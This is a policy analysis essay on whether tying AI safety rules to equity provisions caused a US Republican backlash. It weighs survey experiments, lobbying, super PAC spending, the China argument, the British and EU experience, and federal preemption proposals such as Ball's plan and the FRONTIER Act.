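Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, tested the effect of adding equity provisions to climate policies. In 2021 they randomly assigned 2,521 adults to five groups. One group rated four climate policies alone, and the others rated the same policies with something added. In the social justice group, the addition was a commission on justice and equity, a commission on how policies affect women and racial minorities, or a rule reserving a quarter of new infrastructure contracts for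 businesses owned by women or minorities. The researchers left out party names so that people would react to the content.

| Addition to the climate policies | Change in average support, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Who moved |
|---|---|---|
| Social justice | −0.05 | Conservatives became less supportive, with no significant gain among liberals |
| Pause on new environmental regulations | −0.08 | Liberals became less supportive, with no significant gain among conservatives |
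| Economic redistribution | 0.00 | Nobody significantly |
| Infrastructure | −0.01 | Nobody significantly |

The social justice additions reduced conservatives' support by about 0.09, roughly a quarter of the distance between "slightly oppose" and "slightly support". That loss is modest, but it happened without a Democratic sponsor or a hostile campaign. The gap between liberals and conservatives grew from 0.27 to 0.35, though the increase fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

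This is the best experimental support for the bundling claim. It also shows that equity provisions aren't the only additions that reduce support, since a deregulatory addition lowered support among liberals in much the same way. But conservatives in the experiment were already lukewarm about the climate policies alone, while most Republicans tell pollsters that they want AI safety rules. An equity provision might reduce support for frontier safety rules more than it did for climate policies, because there is more conservative support to lose, or less, because people care enough about the danger to accept the addition.

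The experiments conflict less than their headlines suggest. English and Kalla changed the argument for a policy, while the climate researchers changed the policy itself. Bergquist and colleagues mostly added economic benefits, and Marshall and colleagues found that the social justice measures put conservatives off but the economic ones did not. The two climate teams still disagree about whether adding economic measures attracts new supporters. This may be because their methods differed, since choosing between two packages is a different task from rating one.

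An administration can publish separate fact sheets on AI safety and equity for a law that covers both, or it can describe a narrow safety rule in the language of equity. The evidence suggests that combining the two subjects in either the policy or the message can lose the support of some conservatives, but it doesn't show which would lose more.

Support also depends on the sponsor. Bergquist and colleagues found that people preferred packages sponsored by both parties to packages sponsored only by Democrats, and that Republicans accounted for the whole difference. Biden's name alone would therefore probably have reduced Republican support for his AI order, even without section 7.

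### What polls can't show about politicians

Republican officials have often done less than Republican voters say they want. About a week after Trump signed an order that made review of models voluntary, most Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll supported a formal review. Supporters of the bundling claim can accept every poll in the table and still argue that bundling alienated officials and donors, not the public. Polls of voters can't refute that, but they make it hard to argue that Republican politicians turned against frontier safety because their voters demanded it. The Senate's 99-to-1 vote against the moratorium on state rules suggests that many of those politicians knew their voters weren't demanding it.

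Politicians can also misjudge what voters think. Bergquist (2019) reported in *Voter Attitudes and Climate Policy*, a presentation to legislators, that elected representatives underestimate public support for climate policy. If the same is true of AI, a Republican senator might assume that voters see safety rules as "woke" because the donors and commentators he hears from do.

But politicians who discount the polls may be right to do so. Gazmararian, Mildenberger and Tingley (2023) point out that real public opinion also shapes what politicians believe, and that support for climate policy falls once people consider the cost. They cite experiments in four countries in which raising the cost of a climate agreement from 1 to 2 percent of GDP cut support by 20 percentage points. The only drawback mentioned in any of the AI polls is slower development. None mentions that a rule might raise prices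 or eliminate jobs, as opponents would in a real campaign.

Direct evidence about officials is scarce. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of local officials from 2022 and 2023. The share who agreed that "AI should be regulated by the government" rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, but Republican officials were not turning against AI regulation as a whole in the year after ChatGPT's release.

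Local officials don't write rules for frontier models, and they have less contact with technology investors than members of Congress or White House staff do. The surveys also ended before the Gemini episode and Trump's return to office. Asking local officials the same question today would show whether support among Republican officials has since fallen back. If it has, while Republican voters' support has held up, that would suggest the backlash began among politicians.

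## Other explanations of the backlash

Republican politicians hear from lobbyists, donors and national security officials as well as from voters. Some of those people would have had reasons to oppose frontier safety rules even if Biden had never mentioned equity.

### Lobbying, and the investors who chose Trump

Complying with frontier safety rules takes time and money, so companies and their investors have an obvious motive to fight them. Transformer's 2024 essay *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* cites a Politico report that companies were already spending tens of millions of dollars to block strict rules on advanced AI and make lawmakers worry about China instead. Meta had thirty lobbyists working on AI, by the essay's count, and an IBM lobbyist told Politico that his company had about ten. The trade association NetChoice and several free-market groups, including R Street,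 were trying to undermine Biden's order.

The author belongs to the AI safety community and wanted AI ethics researchers to join forces with it, so he or she had a reason to stress a common enemy. A count of lobbyists also measures effort, not results. But two of the essay's examples weaken the case that bundling caused the backlash. The Consumer Technology Association apparently led a successful campaign against Connecticut's AI bill, which was about discrimination, so industry lobbyists fought equity rules too. And Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, told people to focus on current problems instead of "speculative future risks", so Meta, at least, thought it would benefit from keeping the two subjects apart.

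Several well-known investors moved to Trump in 2024. In the podcast Lee recorded that December, Ball said they felt they'd had a deal with the Democrats to fund much of the party's agenda in return for being left alone. Askonas thought the change had more to do with profits, because venture capitalists had used up the easy opportunities in business software and were moving into industries that governments already regulated heavily. He also said Democrats had stopped treating technology founders as more admirable than other rich people.

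Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, were the most important of these investors for AI policy. Askonas said a meeting in May 2024 helped lead them to endorse Trump. Biden officials reportedly told Andreessen there not to bother investing in open-source AI because the government would allow only a few companies to build advanced systems. Askonas was repeating what Andreessen had said on another podcast, and he didn't give the officials' version. A New York Times report, as summarised in the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, instead cites Biden's proposed minimum tax on billionaires. Askonas did complain that Biden's order had spread anti-discrimination through the government, but neither the tax nor the reported warning about open source had anything to do with equity.

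What survived of Biden's AI order under Trump fits industry's wishes quite well. The AI Safety Institute survived under a new name, although a lawyer quoted in Fortune (2024) had thought it was among the parts of the order Trump was most likely to kill. Technology companies and think tanks had been pressing Congress to make the institute permanent. The reporting duty did not survive, and Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that industry as well as Republicans had considered it an overreach.

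The most direct sign of influence came in May 2026, when Trump postponed his order on frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported that technology billionaires had persuaded him to do so. Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, reportedly argued that government review would turn into licensing, delay releases and help China. None of those objections concerns equity. The order Trump signed in June cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

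But industry interest doesn't explain the campaign against equity language. Companies gained nothing when the White House told NIST to delete references to diversity from a voluntary framework, and Trump's order on "woke AI" created more paperwork for companies that sell chatbots to the government.

### Leading the Future

Campaign spending shows more specifically that some of these investors wanted to stop state AI rules. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025, seven months after Trump revoked Biden's order, so it can't have caused the repeal. Its founders were reacting to the Senate's recent vote against a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had both supported the moratorium, according to Fortune (2025).

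NOTUS reported that the committee, Leading the Future, raised $50.3 million in 2025. Nearly all of it came from Andreessen, Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Brockman's wife, Anna, who gave $12.5 million each. In the first quarter of 2026, Andreessen Horowitz's management company gave another $25 million, according to the committee's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission. The committee ended March with $51.1 million in hand.

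The committee gave $5 million that quarter to Think Big, an affiliate that works in Democratic races, $5 million to American Mission, which works in Republican ones, and $3 million to a committee in Florida, but paid for no campaign advertising itself. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports these transfers and the network's claim that it had raised more than $140 million. Filings show much less, $80.8 million by the count of Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, an online tracker of the network's finances. Some of the rest was probably pledges, and some may have gone to an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

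Citation Needed also sorts $37.3 million of the network's independent expenditures, which pay for things like advertisements for or against a candidate.

| Purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting Republicans | $18.8 million | 50% |
| Supporting Democrats | $10.3 million | 28% |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.2 million | 22% |
| Opposing Republicans | $0 | 0% |

All the money in the third row went towards defeating Alex Bores, a state legislator running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores wrote New York's RAISE Act, a frontier safety law with no equity provisions among its main duties. The tracker lists no spending against Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's discrimination law, who won a seat in the House that November. The network didn't target every author of a frontier law, since Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, also won a seat without it spending against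 him. It may have picked its races for tactical reasons. But donors who were mainly angry about equity provisions are unlikely to have spent $8.2 million against Bores and nothing against Rutinel.

The AI industry was divided. Public First, a rival network whose donors include Amodei, supports tighter rules. Fortune (2026) reported that groups on its side spent $19 million supporting Bores, more than twice what Leading the Future spent against him. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who told both camps that he would not be guided by either.

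After that, the donors became more careful. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks had put $50.7 million into the primaries, but only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested.

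Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and at least 41 won, compared with 10 of the 17 that Public First backed. The comparison isn't very informative, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. The network also couldn't count on the winners' support. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who became governor-elect of Florida, but he ended up supporting state AI rules that its funders opposed. AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, as the network's spokesman pointed out, so donors who only want to block a law need far fewer senators on their side than donors who want to pass one.

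### Executives who came to miss rules

By June 2026 some people in the industry had begun to want formal regulation. The government had just forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and had managed the launch of OpenAI's latest one. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described a system of company-by-company interventions with few published standards.

*Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Politico report in which executives at frontier AI companies called this approach more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. PYMNTS drew on the same report, so it isn't an independent source. It quotes Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, who wanted to avoid "an ad hoc process and a one-off license process". Companies were nervous about pressing the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls.

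If the executives really did now prefer Biden's proposals, his equity provisions can't have bothered them very much, because those provisions hadn't changed since 2023. The alternative had changed, since in 2024 they could hope for no rules at all, and by 2026 they faced rules they couldn't predict.

However, Constantin writes as though the people who paid for deregulation were the same people who regretted it. The executives who regretted it were anonymous and worked at frontier companies. Ball told Lee that Trump's supporters in technology were mostly start-up founders and venture capitalists, and nothing in the report shows that Andreessen or Horowitz had changed their minds.

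### Andreessen's list of enemies

Andreessen had more than a financial interest in the question. On October 16, 2023, two weeks before Biden signed his order, he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on his firm's website. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes a passage about a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology. Andreessen lists twelve names he thinks the campaign has gone by, including "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety", "sustainability" and "risk management". 404 Media notes that he also called impeding AI "a form of murder".

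Andreessen, an opponent of regulation, did the bundling here. He put both camps on one list only months after AI ethics researchers had attacked the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause. He can't have got the idea from Biden's order, which didn't exist yet, but he could have got it from earlier government documents, such as the risk framework NIST published that January. However, his list also includes "the limits of growth" and "sustainability", and he dates the campaign to the 1960s, so he seems to have been fitting AI into a much older quarrel with environmentalists and corporate critics.

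The list doesn't mention race, sex, bias or diversity. Its items are all things Andreessen thinks hold back growth. A frontier safety rule with no equity content would still have offended him, because existential risk is itself on the list. He also wasn't against helping disadvantaged people. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), which the firm reposted in January 2026, he and Horowitz discuss how technology can "support marginalized communities", according to the summary.

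Removing the equity section from Biden's order would therefore not have helped win him over, and making the safety rules voluntary might not have either. Mike Masnick of TechDirt, quoted by The Week, recalls that investors such as Andreessen protested loudly when the Biden administration worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on "voluntary testing".

A manifesto by one investor is weak evidence of what officials thought, even if they listened to him. He called risk management an enemy, but the administration kept the government's testers of frontier AI models and asked for stricter screening of synthetic DNA. The tech right didn't share a single doctrine, either. Musk supported SB 1047, though Askonas suggested that he may have wanted to hamper his rivals in California.

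### China as a reason and as a justification

The argument about China is that if American companies have to wait for regulators while Chinese companies don't, China may take the lead in a technology with large military and economic uses. Askonas told Lee that in Washington this argument was "way stronger" than the case for pausing AI or limiting the computing power used to train it. He thought safety advocates would do better by tying their proposals to the threat from China.

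In a June 2026 interview reported in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, Sacks said America was "only six to nine months ahead". He argued that it could lose the race if it created an "FDA for AI", an agency that approves models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. If all progress stopped during the wait for approval, 90 days would use up between a third and a half of the lead he described, and 30 days between a ninth and a sixth. In practice, a developer can use a model internally and train the next one while the government examines it, so the loss would be smaller.

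The argument about China applies much less to Biden's reporting requirement, which didn't make companies wait for anyone's approval. Reporting would have taken some staff time and barely reduced the lead over China. Fear of China could explain a refusal to require licenses for models, but on its own it is a poor explanation for abolishing the reports.

If the Politico report cited by Transformer was right, companies had also been promoting the argument for their own purposes. Backers of the super PAC Leading the Future used it too. When the group launched, Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, warned that bad policy would put "America's economic strength and national security" at risk, Fortune reported.

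Concern about China can lead politicians to support opposite policies. In Lee's podcast, Ball said some Republicans wanted to restrict open-source models because Chinese companies could copy them, while others wanted to spread them so that the world would build on American technology. Askonas similarly said that export controls slow Chinese developers but also create a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. Gioino (2026) reported in August that Senate Democrats, including Kirsten Gillibrand, blamed the Trump administration's unclear AI policy for driving American companies towards cheaper Chinese models.

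Many officials probably believed they were in a race with China. Their belief helps explain why Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026. Industry pressure explains his decision less easily, because the heads of the leading companies were asking for a slowdown. But to decide which rules to cut, officials also needed a view about the burdens of regulation, and people who already disliked regulation could present their dislike as concern about China. The race was also no reason to delete the word "fairness" from instructions to scientists.

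### Britain, Paris and Brussels

Other governments retreated from AI safety or AI regulation at about the same time. If they did so without a campaign against "woke AI", something else must have caused their retreat, and it may have contributed to the backlash in the United States too.

The first signs of the backlash came before Trump's return. AI Now Institute says that towards the end of Biden's term, his administration was starting to treat enabling the AI industry as the government's main job, and cites an October 2024 speech by his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. Biden's staff didn't object to equity, so their change of emphasis can't have been a reaction against it.

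At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vance said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", as quoted in the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which dozens of countries, including China, supported. The American refusal fits the bundling claim fairly well, because the administration was removing the language of inclusion from its own documents and was unlikely to sign an international statement with "inclusive" in its title. But Vance also attacked regulation in general in the speech, so the title may not have mattered much.

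Britain gave a different reason. Its government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. This is almost the opposite of complaining about too much safety. But it gives some support to people who want to separate equity and AI safety, because a government that wanted more on security did not back a statement about inclusion and sustainability.

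A few days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute and dropped bias from its remit, perhaps partly to please Washington. The institute lost its equity work but kept running, with a narrower focus on serious security risks, and continued to test frontier models.

The EU is the best comparison because its AI Act combines equity and safety in one law more thoroughly than Biden's order did. The act sets duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and lending, and separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2026, The National Law Review reported that the EU had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The EU did not postpone the duties on the most capable models.

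| | Prominent campaign against "woke AI"? | Equity work | Frontier safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Officials removed equity language and opposed Colorado's law | Reporting duty ended, voluntary testing continued |
| Britain | No | The institute dropped bias | The institute continued under a new name |
| European Union | No | Duties on high-risk uses postponed | Duties on the most capable models stayed in place |

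The European case counts against the idea that a backlash against equity provisions inevitably weakens frontier safety rules too. The EU put both in one law, then backed away from the part closer to equity and left the frontier part alone. Cost is the obvious explanation for the difference, since the high-risk duties reach thousands of ordinary businesses and the frontier duties reach a handful of developers. AI Now Institute describes a "regulatory chill" spreading in the EU, which companies had worked hard to bring about. Transformer cites research by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that two-thirds of the meetings members of the European Parliament held about AI in 2023 were with industry and trade associations.

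None of these governments acted in isolation. American officials openly objected to European technology rules, so part of the EU's retreat could be an effect of Trump's policy and not independent evidence about what caused the backlash. The same problem applies to the renaming of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which involved all of these governments. According to the German Marshall Fund, it is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United States remained a member, alongside eight other countries and the EU. The other members may have lost interest in the word "safety", or they may have given it up to keep the United States in.

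### Motive and public argument

These explanations are compatible with one another and with the claim that tying AI governance to equity provoked the backlash. Investors wanted fewer obligations on AI companies, and many officials wanted to beat China, but neither group could easily win over Republicans who distrusted large technology companies. Complaints about equity gave both groups a better argument to use with those Republicans. Sacks had made this point on the *All-In* podcast.

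On this account, the argument matters less than the motive, because people with a strong motive can find another argument. For example, Leading the Future's donors objected to Bores's position on AI regulation, but the super PAC could not tell Democratic primary voters in Manhattan that the RAISE Act was "woke". Its affiliate attacked him from the left instead. Wright reported for CNN that one advertisement, about deportations, blamed Bores for having worked at Palantir, a technology company whose software immigration agents use. Joe Lonsdale, one of Palantir's founders, was among the super PAC's backers.

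Equity provisions could still have made a difference where the motive was weak or the decision was close. A Republican senator with no view on frontier models might have ignored a venture capitalist's complaints about cost but listened to a complaint about DEI. There is little sign of this in state legislatures. The German Marshall Fund counts nine state bills on the safety practices of AI developers, of which Democrats proposed four, Republicans four, and members of both parties one. Such an effect is more likely in the White House, where Trump revoked Biden's order as one item on a long list and safety had few defenders. Leicht's explanation of why Sacks targeted safety advocates also depends on their lack of Republican allies.

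The motives also help distinguish the effects of each cause. The administration would probably still have deleted references to diversity without the investors and the fear of China, but it would have had less reason to end the reporting duty. The investors would have wanted that duty gone even if there had been no equity provisions, but Sacks would have needed a different way to persuade conservatives to care about state AI laws.

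## Proposals to separate safety from equity

Some people who think the link with equity has hurt frontier safety have tried to separate the two. A few changed the message for conservative audiences. Others proposed a trade in which Congress would pass frontier safety rules and the states would give up some of their power to regulate AI, including on algorithmic discrimination.

### Taking the case to conservatives

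In 2024, the alignment research company AE Studio pitched alignment to members of the House AI task force, senior congressional staff and think tank researchers. According to *Making a conservative case for alignment*, its staff described the work as a way of preserving what conservatives value, and contrasted it with "less serious attempts to just make AI woke or regulate away innovation". Before asking for anything, they explained how little anyone knows about what happens inside a model, then described security holes at leading AI companies and Chinese theft of trade secrets.

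The company says this worked better than it expected. Lawmakers began to suggest remedies themselves, such as more money for the AI Safety Institute. When lawmakers asked how to solve the alignment problem, the company's staff proposed a public-private research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and the staff report that lawmakers responded well to the idea.

This account is AE Studio's own, and the company names no lawmaker and reports no vote. It asked for research money rather than duties on developers, and its pitch dismissed both regulation and "woke" AI, so the warm reception can't show that Republicans would accept frontier safety rules once the equity provisions were gone. AE Studio itself predicted that the incoming government would not tolerate safety techniques that made AI less capable.

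Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor who calls himself a conservative, asked conservatives for much more in a September 2025 talk at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, which had about 1,200 registered attendees. The other speakers included Vought, who later wrote the guidance on "woke AI", and Dhillon, whose civil rights division later took Colorado to court. *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025), the published text, argues that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than any human, would ruin human survival, education, work, marriage and religion. Miller spends most of the talk on the last four because he has found many people seem oddly unconcerned about extinction.

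He compares AI systems to immigrants who will take Americans' jobs and never assimilate. He warns that AI tutors would teach children "Bay Area leftist, secular, globalist, transhumanist values". He proposes a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, backed by treaties and a campaign to treat its developers as traitors and apostates.

Miller considers the talk "pretty successful" and mentions good questions from the audience, interest from conservative media and an interview with a correspondent for Steve Bannon's *War Room*. Again, the only account is the speaker's own, and an audience's interest does not show that it would support a bill. One reader, Kaj Sotala, objected that Miller had demonised much of the AI safety community. Miller had listed "Rationalists", a community that includes many safety researchers, among the people who worship a coming superintelligence, and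 Sotala expected sympathetic listeners to discount the people who had worked hardest on the problem. Miller replied that technical safety work often just helps companies look responsible, and that moral stigma is the main power the public has over those companies.

Miller kept AI safety tied to the culture war but replaced liberal causes with conservative ones. A Democrat who heard the speech could reasonably have concluded that fear of superintelligence was a conservative cause. If partisan framing hurts frontier safety, Miller's should hurt it too, unless Democrats never hear it.

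### Ball's bargain

In the autumn of 2025 Dean Ball proposed something closer to a deal. He had by then worked in the Trump administration, where he helped draft the order against "woke AI". His plan, published as *Be It Enacted* in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, has four parts:

- Existing common law, under which people can sue for harm they have suffered, continues to apply to AI.
- Companies that spend heavily on AI research must disclose how they test for frontier risks and what they do about them.
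- Companies with widely used language models must publish a "model specification", a document setting out how they intend the model to behave, including any political or cultural bias they have built in and any changes they make for children.
- For three years, states may not enact laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health.

Ball used two thresholds because the two kinds of disclosure suit different companies. Safe Superintelligence, which plans to sell nothing until it has built a superintelligence, would have to explain its safety work but would have no product to write a specification for. Character.AI, which runs popular companion chatbots, would probably have to publish a specification but not explain its safety work. Ball credits the writer Nathan Lambert with the idea of using model specifications in policy. He says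 the requirement to publish them also builds on a disclosure concept in the "woke AI" order, so his bill would have turned part of a complaint about ideology into a general duty to be open about a model's values.

The ban on state laws would have expired after three years, while the disclosure duties would have been permanent. These terms offered safety advocates less than they appear to. Ball modelled the frontier duty on California's SB 53, which had just become law, and he notes that most frontier developers already wrote such documents. Safety advocates would therefore have gained a national version of something they mostly had. In return, states could not have required more disclosure from developers for three years.

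Anton Leicht backed the plan's general direction a week later. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, he argued that the industry and the safety movement were both wrong to believe they could win the coming fight over state laws. He expected both to lose as AI became a bigger political issue and larger factions took it over. He thought trading broad preemption for narrow frontier safety measures would keep the issue on track while there was still time.

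Ball mostly worries about a flood of premature state laws, and Leicht about mass politics. Neither man's case depends on the claim that bundling safety with equity provoked the backlash. Still, the deal would have separated the two issues as people who blame bundling recommend, by putting frontier safety in a federal statute and leaving discrimination to general law.

The White House initially wanted only the industry's half. Its legislative framework of March 2026 didn't even include mandatory reporting on frontier risk, according to Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again*. Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read writer on AI risk, welcomed the framework's protections for free speech but complained in *The Federal AI Policy Framework* that it would replace state laws in the most important areas with "essentially nothing".

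### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte had supported the ten-year moratorium and spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan wrote that she took part because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026).

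The draft would require much more of frontier developers than Ball's proposal would. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It would have to report a critical safety incident to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faced imminent death or serious injury. Fines would reach $1 million a day. The developer would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", an outside auditor licensed by CAISI, to check that it was following its plan and that the plan was good enough.

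CAISI would gain a firm legal basis for the first time, receive up to $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, and be allowed to pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. Bullock adds that it would leave NIST and become something close to a regulator. He considers its power to write detailed rules the draft's main advantage over state laws. Illinois also requires audits, but developers choose and pay their auditors, and he expects auditors to compete by being lenient. A federal agency that can set minimum standards and revoke licences could prevent that. California's law has a similar gap, since xAI complied by publishing a framework that describes its safety work only in general terms.

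Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill separates frontier safety from equity, and its summary lists no provision on algorithmic discrimination. But the bill has 45 sections and combines frontier safety with many other subjects, including teacher training, forecasts of job losses, research on cooling data centres, and a study of whether the government has pressured AI companies to restrict speech. Ball once complained that Democrats used every bill to advance every priority, and the same complaint could be made about this bill.

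In return, the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. It would leave in place laws of general applicability and laws about how people use AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the override would cover the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, a California law on disclosing training data, and parts of another California law on labelling AI-generated content.

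Bullock thinks the draft would reach further, because courts would probably look at what a state law does in practice, not what it claims to regulate. He cites a Supreme Court case in which California had banned the sale of certain pork to influence slaughterhouses, which federal law covers. The court held that the ban amounted to regulating slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, the draft could override a state rule about using a model if a developer could comply only by retraining the model. Although the draft left out equity, Bullock is almost certain that it would override the replacement for Colorado's discrimination act, as well as Texas's AI law, which Republicans wrote. He thinks it might also override state laws protecting children from chatbots.

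Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, criticised the draft's preemption clause. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft could not serve as a basis for dialogue. Chip Roy, a very conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter" (quoted in Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Bullock thought the draft contained the best federal framework anyone had proposed for frontier safety, but that its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good as written. He suggested "one-to-one" preemption, under which Congress would override only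 state rules on catastrophic risk.

### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

The sponsors largely took this approach. They split the draft into separate bills to suit House committees and introduced the safety part as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The summary names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the intended targets. It says the act would preserve state rules on how people use AI, laws protecting minors, and generally applicable laws.

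The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with a right to a hearing and to judicial review. No federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds in any other way, which would prevent a repeat of the improvised order against Anthropic that June. Auditors would assess whether the largest developers' precautions are adequate, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

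| Proposal | Main frontier duties | What states would lose | State power over AI discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's plan, autumn 2025 | Published safety practices | New laws aimed at developers in four areas, for three years | None over developers, apart from general law |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Safety plans, incident reports, outside audits | Laws on developing models, for three years | Only over use, plus general law |
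| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The same, plus emergency orders | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Largely kept |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Stronger audits, plus orders to fix weak safeguards | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Largely kept |

The last row is Trahan's response to the midterm elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. On November 19 she published an outline that turns the preemption clause into a minimum standard, so that stricter state laws on frontier AI would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December 1 and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Broadband Breakfast reported that she had not released the full text by the end of November. Any bill that has not passed lapses when the new Congress meets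 on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

If the national rule were only a floor, little of the original trade would remain, because companies wanted one rule for the whole country and would still face stricter rules in any state that wrote them.

### Who would pay

Automated systems already harm people by discriminating, as when the hospital algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. An article in Lawfare objected to the 2025 moratorium partly because it would have stopped states from acting even against measurable harm such as discriminatory lending. Ball's plan is far narrower, but part of the objection still applies. Everyone would benefit from frontier safety rules, but much of the burden would fall on people whom a biased system turns down for a job or a loan, and they had no part in the deal.

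Ball argues that people would keep most of their protection, because civil rights and consumer protection laws apply to a decision whether or not software helped to make it. His plan restricts only laws aimed at developers, so a state could still regulate how schools or mental health professionals use AI. The restriction would end after three years.

This answer is fair but incomplete, because someone who has been unfairly rejected usually sees only one decision, whereas a developer can compare thousands. Colorado's original act included a duty to explain how a system had been checked for bias, and Ball's plan would have stopped other states from copying it. Three years may also be a long time in this field. Doug Fiefia, the Republican behind Utah's frontier bill, called it "a lifetime in AI" when criticising preemption in the federal bill, as Keith reports.

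The FRONTIER Act largely avoids the problem. States could still deal with harms involving employment and discrimination, according to a reporter quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). This is not certain, because courts could read the bill's references to developers broadly. But the bill shows that Congress can leave equity out of frontier safety rules without taking discrimination law away from the states. Ball's plan both left equity out of a safety bill and limited what states do about it, and only the limit on states would hurt victims of discrimination.

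### The case for a joint coalition

Many safety advocates think that separating safety from equity would offend allies they need. The alliance that fought the 2025 moratorium included unions, child safety groups, civil rights advocates and conservative populists. Frontier safety groups could not have beaten the industry alone. Companies lobby against both discrimination bills and frontier bills, so supporters of each have a reason to help the other. Both kinds of law may also require developers to test their systems and disclose what they find.

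Leicht, a critic of this strategy, describes its reasoning fairly in *The Flood*. The strategy's supporters expect Democrats to drive technology regulation, and they believe no Democrat can build a majority against unions, child safety groups and public opinion. They also expect state laws and growing public interest to keep improving the terms on offer, so they want to defeat weak deals quickly.

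They acted on this in June 2026, when ARI, the advocacy group that had once campaigned to save the AI Safety Institute, ran advertisements against Trahan over her draft. By Leicht's account, the advertisements left out the draft's safety rules and focused on preemption, linking it to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. The campaign is a clear example of what supporters of separation object to, because a group founded on concern about AI safety used civil rights to attack the most ambitious federal safety bill yet drafted.

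Leicht liked the draft, but he doesn't call the alliance's strategy unreasonable. He objects that most members of the alliance would never accept preemption in exchange for frontier safety rules alone, so safety groups that depend on them can't either. He also worries that politicians who care about catastrophic risk but disagree with the alliance on copyright, privacy or jobs may stay away after seeing what happened to Trahan. He wants many separate safety organisations, some that conservatives trust and some that left-wing populists trust, because a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate.

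So far events have favoured the coalition's bet. Within six months the preemption clause was narrowed from all laws on model development to three subjects, and then changed to a floor that lets states set stricter rules. The coalition can claim some credit for the first change, though Bullock and others had also asked for it, and the second was due in large part to an election. The improved draft still has to become law. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, so they will need Republican votes to pass it, and then Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

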